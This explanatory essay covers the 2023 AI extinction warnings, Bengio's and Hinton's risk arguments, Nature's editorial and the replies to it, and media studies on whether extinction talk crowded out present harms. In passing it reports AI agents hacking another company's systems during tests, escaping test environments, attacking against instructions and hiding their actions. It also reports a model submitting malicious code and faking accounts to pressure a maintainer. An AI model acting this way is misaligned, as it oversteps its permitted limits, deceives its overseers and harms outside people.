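# Nature and the AI extinction warnings of 2023

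## The warnings of 2023 and who made them

In two open statements, one in March 2023 and one in May, some of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) warned that the technology could lead to human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, also explained at length why they had become afraid. Newspapers and governments took up the subject within weeks, and the scientific journal Nature took a side in an editorial.

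An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide dictatorship that never ended would count, even if it killed nobody. AI safety is research on keeping capable AI systems under control and preventing catastrophes. AI ethics is research on bias, accountability and other harms of AI systems in use, such as a hiring program that ranks women below equally qualified men. The two communities overlap, but in 2023 they argued about which dangers deserved attention.

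Nature is a British weekly, founded in 1869, and scientists know it chiefly for peer-reviewed research, which outside specialists check before the editors accept it. It also publishes news, features, editorials and readers' letters. Journalists write the news stories, which report what other people think, while editorials give the journal's own opinion. Carvalho, Lima and Alves (2024), in *40 years of editorials*, an essay for a Brazilian public health journal, defend taking political positions in editorials, arguing that science was never outside politics. Editorials may appear with little or no review, according to *Quantitative research assessment*, a paper on how academics game measures of their output. An editorial in Nature is therefore an opinion, even though it appears alongside peer-reviewed research, but it has a large audience. Felt and Frantz (2025), in *The Shifting ‘Self’ of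 Science’s Self-Governing Capacity*, analysed 898 articles on research misconduct from Nature and its American counterpart Science. They treat both journals as voices for the scientific community in public debate, with readers among policymakers.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from new technology, dated its open letter 22 March 2023, days after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its language model GPT-4. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly.

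The demand did not cover most work on AI. Companies could keep selling and refining their existing systems, and research in general could continue. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which followed on 31 March, describes the target as a very small group of developers able to train anything larger than GPT-4.

The letter gave little detail on enforcement. Its signatories asked for a verifiable pause without explaining how anyone would verify it, as Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time. The institute later proposed measuring the computation used in a training run and halting runs above a threshold, which it did not specify.

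The signatories' main reason was that laboratories were racing to release systems that, in the letter's words, not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They then asked a series of questions about machines flooding the public with propaganda, the automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control of civilisation. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. To support its claim that the risks are profound, the institute cited a well-known paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the harms of large language models, alongside Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a founding text on existential risk from AI.

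The laboratories and outside experts were to use the six months to write shared, independently audited safety rules that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That standard is demanding because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Governments were to set up regulators, track large stocks of computing power, make developers liable for harm and pay for safety research. The institute argued that six months was too short for rivals abroad to catch up. It cited as a precedent the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them.

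Institute staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups. Bengio and Russell signed it, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Hinton's name is not on the institute's list of prominent signatories. The number of signatures passed 1,100 by 29 March and reached 27,565 by 5 May. Pranksters added a few fake names early on, after the text leaked.

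No pause followed. Bengio had not expected six months to be enough, but "we have to start somewhere", he told reporters, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an account from Mila, the Montreal institute he founded. In September, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the organisers had failed to win a pause, although the argument had deepened public unease about AI. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the developer Inflection AI, told Axios that the letter had hurt its own cause because its authors had lost credibility with the engineers they needed to persuade. The Future of Life Institute's press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), was more positive. It listed a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. These all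 came after the letter, but they also came after ChatGPT, which might have brought legislators to the subject on its own.

Two of the companies did eventually stop some training, more than three years later and for narrower reasons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that OpenAI had halted part of its training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Anthropic halted the training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. Each company chose the length and scope of its pause, so neither came close to the joint, verifiable halt that the 2023 letter called for. In the same weeks, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if necessary.

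### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." In a preamble, the centre said it wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such fears and to let them see how many others shared them.

Hinton and Bengio headed the list. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also names the chief executives of three leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Russell and Ilya Sutskever, a scientist who had worked on every version of GPT up to then. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed, and neither did LeCun, who worked there. CBS News' *AI could pose "risk of extinction" akin to nuclear war and pandemics* reported more than 300 signatories at the release.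 This was far fewer than the pause letter had, but the centre had confirmed each of them by email or personal contact.

DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) observed that the one-sentence statement does not say how extinction might come about, how likely it is, what to do or who should do it. The statement names one outcome and makes no demand, whereas the pause letter had covered a range of harms, from propaganda to the loss of control, and tied them to a demand with a deadline. This probably explains why Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the statement but are all missing from the institute's list of prominent supporters of the pause. The pause would have stopped their own laboratories, while a call to treat extinction as a priority committed them to nothing in particular. The statement's brevity made a broad coalition possible, but it also left unclear what the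 signatories agreed on.

Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, gave more detail when CBS News asked. He said malicious people might use AI to design a pathogen worse than any natural one, or release a system built to attack humanity. In a slower scenario, companies and states would hand over more and more decisions to AI to stay competitive, until switching it off was no longer practical. Hendrycks also said in the press release that the world had to deal with immediate problems such as misinformation at the same time.

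### Hinton's change of mind

Hinton, then 75, confirmed on 1 May 2023 that he had left Google after working there part-time for a decade. CNN reported that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI and did not want to attack the company.

For most of his career Hinton had thought computer models weaker than the brain. By that spring, he said in an interview quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, he had "suddenly switched" his view of whether machines would become more intelligent than people. The way digital systems learn was a large part of the reason. Identical copies of a neural network can each learn from different data and then pool the results at once, whereas people must teach each other slowly, in words. In remarks to the BBC that Fortune (2023) reported on 2 May, Hinton compared this to 10,000 people who all know something as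 soon as one of them learns it.

This argument about speed gives a reason to expect machines to overtake people, but does not by itself give a reason to expect them to harm people. Hinton's reasons for expecting harm were at that point more varied and less worked out. He thought it hard to keep "bad actors" from misusing the technology. He expected a flood of fake text and pictures that ordinary readers could not tell from real ones, and he thought that AI might get round its restrictions by manipulating people, having learned how from us. Asked in March whether AI could wipe out humanity, he had said only that it was "not inconceivable". He also said, in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*, that far more people were working on making AI more capable than on keeping it under control, and he urged young researchers to consider where they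 could make the most difference.

### Bengio's argument

Bengio's case is the more systematic. He published it on his website some time after the extinction statement, as a dialogue with a sceptic who believes there is nothing to worry about. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls an AI "superhuman" if it outperforms people across a vast array of tasks, and "superdangerous" if it would also threaten humanity should it have the wrong goals. He then divides the question of catastrophe into four statements and invites readers to put a probability on each:

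- A: within ten years we will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend.
- D: given A, and either B or C, existing defences will protect us.

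All four assume that governments bring in no relevant new regulation. The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. As an illustration, if a reader answers 50% for A, 20% for B, 30% for C and 80% for D, the middle term is 44% and the whole product is 4.4%. So someone who thinks each bad step is less likely than not, and who trusts our defences, still gets a chance of about one in 23. The formula treats B and C as independent, but they may well not be. If the same careless conditions encourage both, the true figure is somewhat lower. Bengio offered the formula as an approximation and as a way to find out which step people disagree about.

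For A he relied on the pace of recent progress. Because of ChatGPT and GPT-4, he had cut his estimate of the time to superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. He granted that important pieces were still missing, above all in reasoning, but said enormous sums were being spent to find them. He knew of no evidence that a machine could not match a brain. He also used Hinton's point that computers can copy trillions of learned values to each other, while people pass on a few bits per second through language.

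B requires only one person. Many people in history have wished for mass death, and software is far easier to obtain than nuclear material. Because B and C both depend on what *someone* on Earth does, Bengio reckoned that cutting the number of people with access by a factor of a thousand would reduce the overall risk by almost as much.

An AI system could be dangerous without malice. Engineers do not know how to specify human intentions completely, and a system that optimises an imperfect version of them will exploit the gap, much as companies find loopholes in laws. A system can also reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and gains resources, so it could develop a drive for self-preservation that nobody programmed. Hinton's argument from speed lacked this explanation.

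As for D, society built its defences against human attackers. Cutting an AI system off from the internet helps little if it can persuade its operators, and unplugging it may fail if it has copied itself or people depend on it.

The sceptic in the dialogue objects that scenarios so uncertain should count for almost nothing. Bengio answers that "uncertain" does not mean "unlikely", and that a plausible danger is worth investigating even when its details are unclear, because the size of the possible loss justifies the expense. He also replies to the claim, known as the distraction argument, that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from present harms. Nobody ignores future rises in sea level just because climate change is already causing droughts, he writes, and audits, oversight and testing would help against both kinds of harm. His reply shows that the two concerns are compatible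 in principle, but not whether they competed for attention in practice.

### Where they stand in 2026

In the FAQ, Bengio suggested that a superhuman system might be safe if it only answered questions and had no goals of its own. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit, with $30 million to build "non-agentic" AI of this kind (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). Its funding now includes CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany (The Korea Times, 2026, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*). Bengio also acknowledged in the FAQ that a programmer can turn such a system into an agent by adding a few lines of code, so he never offered the technical fix without political controls.

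Bengio proposed those controls to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* names three global threats: catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power and the loss of control over AI. He asked for licences and compulsory liability insurance, and for developers to satisfy independent experts that a system is safe before they train it and again before they deploy it. The pause letter had put the same burden of proof on developers, but with a six-month limit. Bengio told the Council that the danger was "not inevitable". Two weeks later, in an open letter to AI researchers, Bengio (2026) admitted that he had long played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm.

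Bengio's evidence has changed more than his argument. Statement C was a forecast in 2023, but by 2026 he could point to AI agents that had escaped their test environments, launched cyberattacks in violation of their instructions and hidden what they had done. These cases are strong evidence that misaligned behaviour is real, but weaker evidence that an AI has plans against humanity. Nolan reported that Redwood Research, an outside group that examined OpenAI's incident, attributed the behaviour to the pursuit of a high score on the task and did not find a longer-term scheme.

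Hinton, too, now talks more about goals than about speed. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that he and his peers had assumed throughout their careers that it would be good for neural networks to become more intelligent than people. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*, for Forbes Australia, that he conceded that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is closer than he ever believed, and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He told the audience that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. Developers now train their models partly on people's ratings of the answers, and Hinton objects that this produces answers people like without ensuring that the system has the goals the developers intended. He compared human supervision of such a system to a five-year-old in charge of a very tough adult. Paul Christiano,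 who helped invent that training method and gave the lecture, described the risk of an AI takeover within three years as high.

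## What Nature's editorial argued and how it was answered

In late June 2023, four weeks after the extinction statement, Nature published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". This account relies on independent works that discuss the editorial, and does not survey everything the journal has published on AI. The main source is *Big bang, low bar* (2024) by the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price, a critic of the editorial. It quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", whereas serious discussion of actual risks, and action to contain them, are.

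Price also quotes two supporting claims. The first, the distraction argument, is that the fears resemble "a magician's sleight of hand" that draws attention away from the real issues. The second is that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulating them. Either claim could be true without the other, since talk of extinction could distract the public without helping any company, or help companies while the public still worried about bias and misinformation. Neither claim bears on whether the danger is real. Companies can profit from fear of a real danger, as makers of smoke alarms do.

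The contrast between "existential" and "actual" risks is ambiguous. It may mean that people should discuss present harms first, or that the existential risks do not exist. Price took it as a dismissal of the risks, and his reply is strongest against that reading.

### The reply from Price and Connelly

Price and Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, replied to the editorial within a month. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) urged the journal to reconsider. Both had a professional stake, since Connelly directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Price had been its academic director. Price later developed the reply into *Big bang, low bar*, which passed peer review. He wanted a slogan as memorable as "correlation is not causation" for the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely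 ignore it.

The argument starts with the harm done by two kinds of error. A false positive means acting on a danger that does not exist, and a false negative means dismissing one that does. Price and Connelly borrow two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with mild chest pain, because an unnecessary test does little harm compared with sending home someone whose heart is failing. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, acquitting some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. In each case the burden of proof depends on which error is more harmful, so in court it falls on the prosecution.

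Simple cost-benefit arithmetic leads to the same principle. Suppose that a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L, which otherwise happens with probability p. On average the precaution pays for itself when

p × L > C, or p > C / L.

As L grows, the threshold C / L falls. For a loss as large as human extinction, it falls a very long way.

The main historical case is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, to fail. Six months before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had warned their managers of a possible catastrophe, and the day before it they argued for hours against going ahead. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but NASA officials objected, and one said he was "appalled". The managers then overruled their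 engineers.

Price and Connelly draw some rules of thumb for new dangers from experience of this kind. Decision-makers should listen to the experts they can identify, and should not doubt them merely because the message is unwelcome. They should also expect people whose interests the warning threatens to attack the experts' motives, and should ignore such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. That exception matters for AI, because a chief executive who warns about the power of his own product has an interest that does bear on his credibility. The same suspicion applies less to Hinton, who had quit his job at Google, and to Bengio, who worked at a university and a non-profit institute.

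Price admits that the comparison is imperfect. The Thiokol engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted, whereas nobody has yet built the AI that might cause extinction. NASA also had a procedure for hearing the warning, even though it failed, while in 2023 no institution had that job for AI. Price therefore concludes that the responsibility falls for now on any body with influence over the debate, including Nature. He does not mention that the engineers wanted only to postpone one launch until the weather was warmer, which was a limited precaution with an obvious end. It is much harder to say what conditions would make it safe to proceed with AI.

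Finally, Price argues that the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to set the risk aside. Because wrongly dismissing it could be so harmful, they need an exceptionally strong case, and Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to make one. He does not claim that AI will cause extinction, and he grants that major scientists stand on both sides. But he denies that this split gives both sides equal weight in deciding what to do. If half the engineers think a bridge may collapse, it is sensible to inspect it even if the other half disagree.

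### How low the bar would be

Price and Connelly also ask what level of safety would be acceptable. NASA's managers said they had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA's engineers put the risk nearer one in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, a rate close to the engineers' estimate and more than a thousand times the managers' figure.

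Price and Connelly base their limit for AI on a safer industry, commercial aviation. Airlines operate about 100,000 commercial flights a day, or 36.5 million a year. With three serious accidents a year, the rate is about one in 12 million flights, which they round to one in ten million. They offer this as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species.

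Applied to eight billion people, the rate gives

8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 800 expected deaths.

The figure of 800 deaths is an average over imagined cases. In almost all of them nobody dies, and in one out of ten million everybody does. That average is still far worse than the average for a flight. If a serious accident kills all 160 people on an airliner, extinction would kill 50 million times as many. For extinction to have the same expected loss as a single flight, its probability would have to be 50 million times smaller than that of a serious accident, or about one in 500 trillion. No test could establish a probability that low for any new technology.

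Airlines count accidents per flight, but Price and Connelly also do not say whether the limit for AI applies to each new model, each year or the whole future of the technology. If it applied to each model, and developers released 1,000 models that each had a one in ten million chance of causing extinction, the total risk would be about one in 10,000. The airline comparison shows how much caution people already expect in ordinary life, but a regulator could not use it as a standard.

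An obvious objection is that such a low bar lets in too much. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises his victim a fantastically large reward for handing over his wallet. If the promised reward is big enough, its expected value exceeds that of the wallet, however unlikely the story. A paper on speculative science, *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), illustrates how hard it is to keep candidates out. It argues that research into undiscovered physics, some of it connected with consciousness, is a matter of existential concern. Its author thinks the case would hold even if the relevant probabilities were a thousand times lower than estimated, unless Pascal's mugging calls for a heavy discount. The formula can also support opposite conclusions. Someone could claim that delaying AI might deprive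 humanity of the one tool able to stop a future plague, and that claim would pass the same low bar.

Price replies that decision-makers have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise a concern, and that the objection hardly matters for AI because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". The second point is a good one, because if the risk is a few per cent, like the 4.4% in the worked example of Bengio's formula, the ordinary prudence that leads people to insure their houses is enough, without a special principle for minute probabilities. But the argument then depends on the estimates, for which Price cites a survey that Rob Bensinger published in 2021 on a forum for effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk. The respondents already worked on long-term risks from AI, and few people choose that work if they think the risk is negligible.

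A later essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argues that none of the estimates cited in policy debates has a justification that could persuade a sceptic. Price defends them by arguing that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. The Challenger engineers had no large statistical trials either, although they did have data about an existing seal. Price is right that an unreliable estimate is no reason to treat the risk as zero, but it is no reason to treat it as 5% either.

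Much of this disagreement depends on what it means to take a risk seriously. The threshold C / L depends on both the cost of the precaution and the size of the loss. Listening to a warning or funding research requires little, so a small and poorly known probability can justify it. The essay on probabilities considers a more demanding precaution, restricting the open release of AI models. Governments would have to persuade the people and companies who benefit from open models to make a sacrifice because of a speculative danger, and a disputed number is a poor way to persuade them. Price's principle is therefore a strong argument against refusing to discuss extinction, but a much weaker argument for any particular law.

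### The case for urgent risks first

Attention to extinction risk also takes attention away from other problems. The best arguments on the editorial's side concern this effect, and none of them depends on the probability of extinction being zero. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Howard and Narayanan made such an argument in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published on 30 May, the day of the extinction statement. They accept that recent advances may have raised the chance that some future system will wipe out humanity, but doubt that reducing this chance should be a global priority, because a priority has to be urgent as well as important.

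Lazar and colleagues compare the risk of extinction from AI with the other dangers of that spring, when a pandemic was still under way and Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. They argue that if the signatories thought existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should have shut down their data centres and handed everything over to governments. Because the executives had not done so, Lazar and colleagues infer that most signatories expected runaway AI to be some way off and to need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. Work on present harms can begin without such an advance. They add that a society that neglects present harms gives little reason for confidence that it would manage later, harder ones.

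They also worry about who holds power over AI. They argue that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever a rogue AI might do, and sooner. In their view, the greatest dangers of past technologies came from people who used them to gather wealth and power, and the industry leaders on the list were in the best position to do that. The rules those leaders proposed for future systems would strengthen their position further. This is a more careful version of the editorial's claim about technology firms, because it identifies a way for companies to benefit without assuming their fears are insincere.

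Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examine a related argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The argument is that if every route to catastrophe depends on human recklessness or malice, society can work on those failings, which it has reason to do anyway, and leave aside scenarios in which machines take over. They object that people may have to study those scenarios to find out which failings matter most. They add that humanity might get only one chance to respond correctly to an AI far beyond human ability. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

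Mittelstadt and Wachter, two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, went further than Lazar and colleagues. In *No need to wait for the future*, a response to Hinton's warnings and the pause letter, they denied that AI was on a path to surpassing human intelligence and questioned whether machines could ever do so. They pointed instead to recruitment software that favours men, plausible but wrong ChatGPT answers that a website for programmers banned, and data centres that use hundreds of thousands of gallons of water a day. If their forecast had been right, time spent on extinction risk would have been largely wasted. The forecast now looks wrong, but the harms they listed did not depend on it.

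The bioethicist Nancy Jecker suggests why the debate might lean towards distant disasters even if nobody is trying to deceive. She says in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* that most people in the technology industry need not fear that a biased algorithm will refuse them a job, a loan or parole. People tend to notice the dangers they can imagine happening to themselves, and extinction would affect executives too. This is a plausible account of how a bias could arise, but it fits the executives who signed the extinction statement better than the many academics who did.

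### Whether society can deal with both

Price and Connelly thought it absurd to choose between present and future risks, since society can address both at once. They also argued that the two kinds of risk affect each other. If addictive apps worsen a mental health crisis, for example, society becomes less able to deal with every other threat.

That August, Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped draft the extinction statement and collect its signatures, made the fuller case in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They trace present and future harms to the same causes, one of which is that engineers cannot reliably make AI systems do what they intend. For example, a health system used software to direct care to the patients with the greatest need. The software measured need by past spending, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it discriminated against them, which nobody had intended.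 It was following the measure rather than the purpose the measure was meant to serve, and Bengio fears the same fault in far more powerful systems.

The other cause is competition without much accountability. Microsoft rushed out a chatbot that threatened its users, and the Dutch tax authority, in the name of efficiency, relied on AI risk profiles when it wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Brauner and Chan propose four remedies:

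- democratic oversight of the computing power and data that developers use, including the monitoring of very large computations;
- independent audits of AI laboratories, backed by safety standards;
- human control of critical decisions, and no lethal autonomous weapons;
- less money for making AI smarter, and more for making it safer and for studying its effects on society.

Hinton's forecast also counts against the argument from urgency, because a distant danger can still be urgent if preparing for it takes long enough. He expected AI to overtake people in 5 to 20 years, and even 20 years is a short time in which to build international institutions.

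Some remedies address both present harms and extinction risk, while others address mainly one. Audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also be used to look for signs that a system is evading control. Monitoring very large computations would do little about a biased hiring program that runs on an ordinary server. Brauner and Chan concede that the two kinds of work sometimes differ. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias from training data, which might be a priority for someone worried about present harms but useless to someone worried about extinction. Although a government can cover both dangers in one law, a researcher can work on only one at a time. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) later used survey experiments to test whether public concern is limited in the same way.

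The two camps were closer on policy than the editorial's title suggests. Lazar and colleagues also wanted precautions, and institutions that reduce existing risks and can respond to new ones. They wanted the public to have a say in whether anyone builds godlike AI. Brauner and Chan could have agreed with nearly all of that. The two camps disagreed most clearly about how prominent extinction should be in public debate.

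### Before and after 2023

On 3 October 2023, Nature printed a letter from two of its critics, Price and Connelly. Price's manuscript of *Big Bang, Low Bar* lists the letter under the title "AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well". A letter gives its writers' opinion, so its publication is no evidence that the editors had changed their minds.

Nature had taken a different tone in 2016. Early that year the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, gave a mocking "Luddite award" to Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and others for their alarm about AI. Nature defended them in an editorial, which Symons describes in *Artificial concerns?*, an article for the bioethics site BioEdge. The journal called machines that improve themselves beyond human control an "extreme scenario, which cannot be discounted", and said it was misleading to dismiss all concerns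 about AI as worries about that scenario. Most of the concerns it defended were more immediate, such as mass surveillance and permanent unemployment.

Both editorials therefore emphasised nearer harms, but the 2016 editorial kept the extreme scenario open, while the 2023 one set it against "actual" risks, possibly because the politics had reversed. In 2016 a pro-technology think tank was ridiculing the fears, and by 2023 the heads of leading AI companies were voicing them. A journal wary of industry therefore had reason to distrust the dismissal in 2016 and the alarm in 2023. Price's principle would have favoured the 2016 wording, since a scenario that nobody can discount meets its low bar.

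The danger of an AI system overstepping its limits and acting against outsiders has also become real since then. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. This happened during a cybersecurity test with open internet access and some safety filters off, and no harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the case in simulation and found that the model often went on attacking even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm a real person. By the editorial's own standard, this danger now deserves serious discussion and action. Human extinction is still a forecast,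 and it would require far more capable systems and the failure of every defence against them.

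## Whether talk of extinction crowded out present harms

The distraction argument is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against it. But it combines several claims, because "attention" can mean different things. Talk of extinction could take up news space that would otherwise have gone to bias or fraud, make the public worry less about present harms, or divert money and lawmakers' time. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, a newspaper might drop a story on biased software without its readers caring any less about bias, and a government might hold a summit on extinction that most voters never hear about.

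Whether the warnings crowded out present harms depends on what would have happened without them, which nobody can observe. Critics blame talk of extinction for hype and investment in AI, but Swoboda and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. They propose that ChatGPT attracted the interest and the money, and that the resulting rush made people worry about extinction. Investment and talk of extinction could therefore have risen together without the talk causing the investment.

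### Space in the news

Content analysis, which sorts texts into categories and counts them, provides the broadest evidence on how much news coverage each kind of risk received. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 online articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that reported negative impacts of AI. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of them. Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and invasions of privacy, in 32.9%. An article could count in several categories.

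The gap exists partly because the societal category combines six kinds of risk, while existential risk is counted separately. Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13.0% of the articles, more than existential risk but less than twice as many. Environmental harms from AI's use of energy and water, which are also present harms, appeared in only 1.86%, about a quarter of the figure for existential risk.

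The researchers started with 1.2 million links that GDELT, a public database of world news, returned for 41 search terms such as "chatbot" and "facial recognition". They kept only articles from English-language national news outlets that the rating website Media Bias/Fact Check had placed on a scale from left to right. They could not retrieve almost three-quarters of the remaining articles because of paywalls and dead pages, so newspapers that charge readers are probably under-represented. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading US dailies, partly fills that gap. It also found more emphasis on everyday uses and current impacts than on speculative futures.

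GPT-4o, a language model, picked out the articles that described an effect of AI, summarised each negative effect in a sentence and assigned each sentence to a category. To check its work, two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these sentences by hand. They agreed almost perfectly with each other, but the model had put 14.6% of the sentences in a category that was wrong and irrelevant. For existential risk, it identified about 36 of the 38 sentences that the researchers put in that category, plus about 12 that they did not. If it made the same errors throughout, the true share of existential risk would be nearer 6% than 7%. A mistake in the model's instructions may explain some of the extra sentences. As printed in the paper's appendix, the entry for existential threats has the definition of a different category, unequal access to AI, so the model seems to have relied mainly on the category's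 name.

These percentages cover only articles that reported some harm. Of the 42,853 articles about AI that the researchers retrieved, 62% reported no harm and fewer than 3% mentioned extinction. An editor could therefore have made room for stories about bias by cutting product news. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites the institute's 2018 study of British coverage, in which nearly 60% of articles centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements.

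The main weakness of this count is that it pools 34 months. A burst of stories about extinction in the spring of 2023 could have displaced other stories for several weeks while barely changing the average.

### Before and after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news articles from the six months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with articles from the six months after it. The sample contains 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, CNN and the Daily Mail. The study period ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement, so it includes the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google but almost none of the coverage of the statement itself.

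The average number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842, a little more than sixfold, although the paper's abstract says tenfold. The share that contained language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, so the number of such articles rose from about 50 a month to about 377. The researchers identified them with software that tags the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning, along with its speaker and topic. Warnings tripled as a share of all the situations the software tagged.

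Two coders independently read 200 sentences with danger language from each period to find out which dangers the articles described. The table excludes sentences in which AI was a remedy for a danger or its role was unclear. The first coder's count is before the slash and the second coder's is after it.

| Danger from AI | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Existential | 23 / 21 | 33 / 35 |
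| Jobs | 6 / 5 | 11 / 16 |
| Cheating and crime | 9 / 4 | 17 / 16 |
| Reported cases | 6 / 0 | 11 / 7 |
| Vague or general | 26 / 32 | 56 / 61 |
| Total | 70 / 62 | 128 / 135 |

Sentences about existential danger increased, but those about other dangers increased faster, so the existential share of the total fell from about a third to about a quarter. Sentences about jobs, crime and reported cases rose from a combined 21 to 39 by one coder's count, and from 9 to 39 by the other's. The numbers are small, and the largest group consists of vague references to "AI risks", some of which may have meant extinction. Even so, the table shows no sign that extinction displaced nearer dangers in the news. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites a 2017 analysis of 30 years of coverage in The New York Times that had already found growing concern about losing control of AI.

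The total space for stories grew sixfold in these months, which counts heavily against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which every story about extinction replaces one about bias. A weaker version could still be true, because stories about present harms might have multiplied even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### Who writes about which risk

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a follow-up by the same team, compares countries and political leanings using 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The articles come from the same database and the same months as those in the first study, so the results do not independently confirm the first count. The follow-up also uses different categories, which group extinction with ordinary malfunctions under failures and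 limitations of AI systems. That category appeared in 20.0% of the American articles, but how much of it concerned extinction is unknown.

In the follow-up, right-leaning American outlets writing within that category concentrated on AI that might annihilate humanity or escape its control, while left-leaning ones wrote about weaknesses such as safety filters that users can easily break. Existential risk also appeared more often in right-leaning outlets in the 27-country count, in 9.1% of their articles compared with 6.8% of those from left-leaning outlets.

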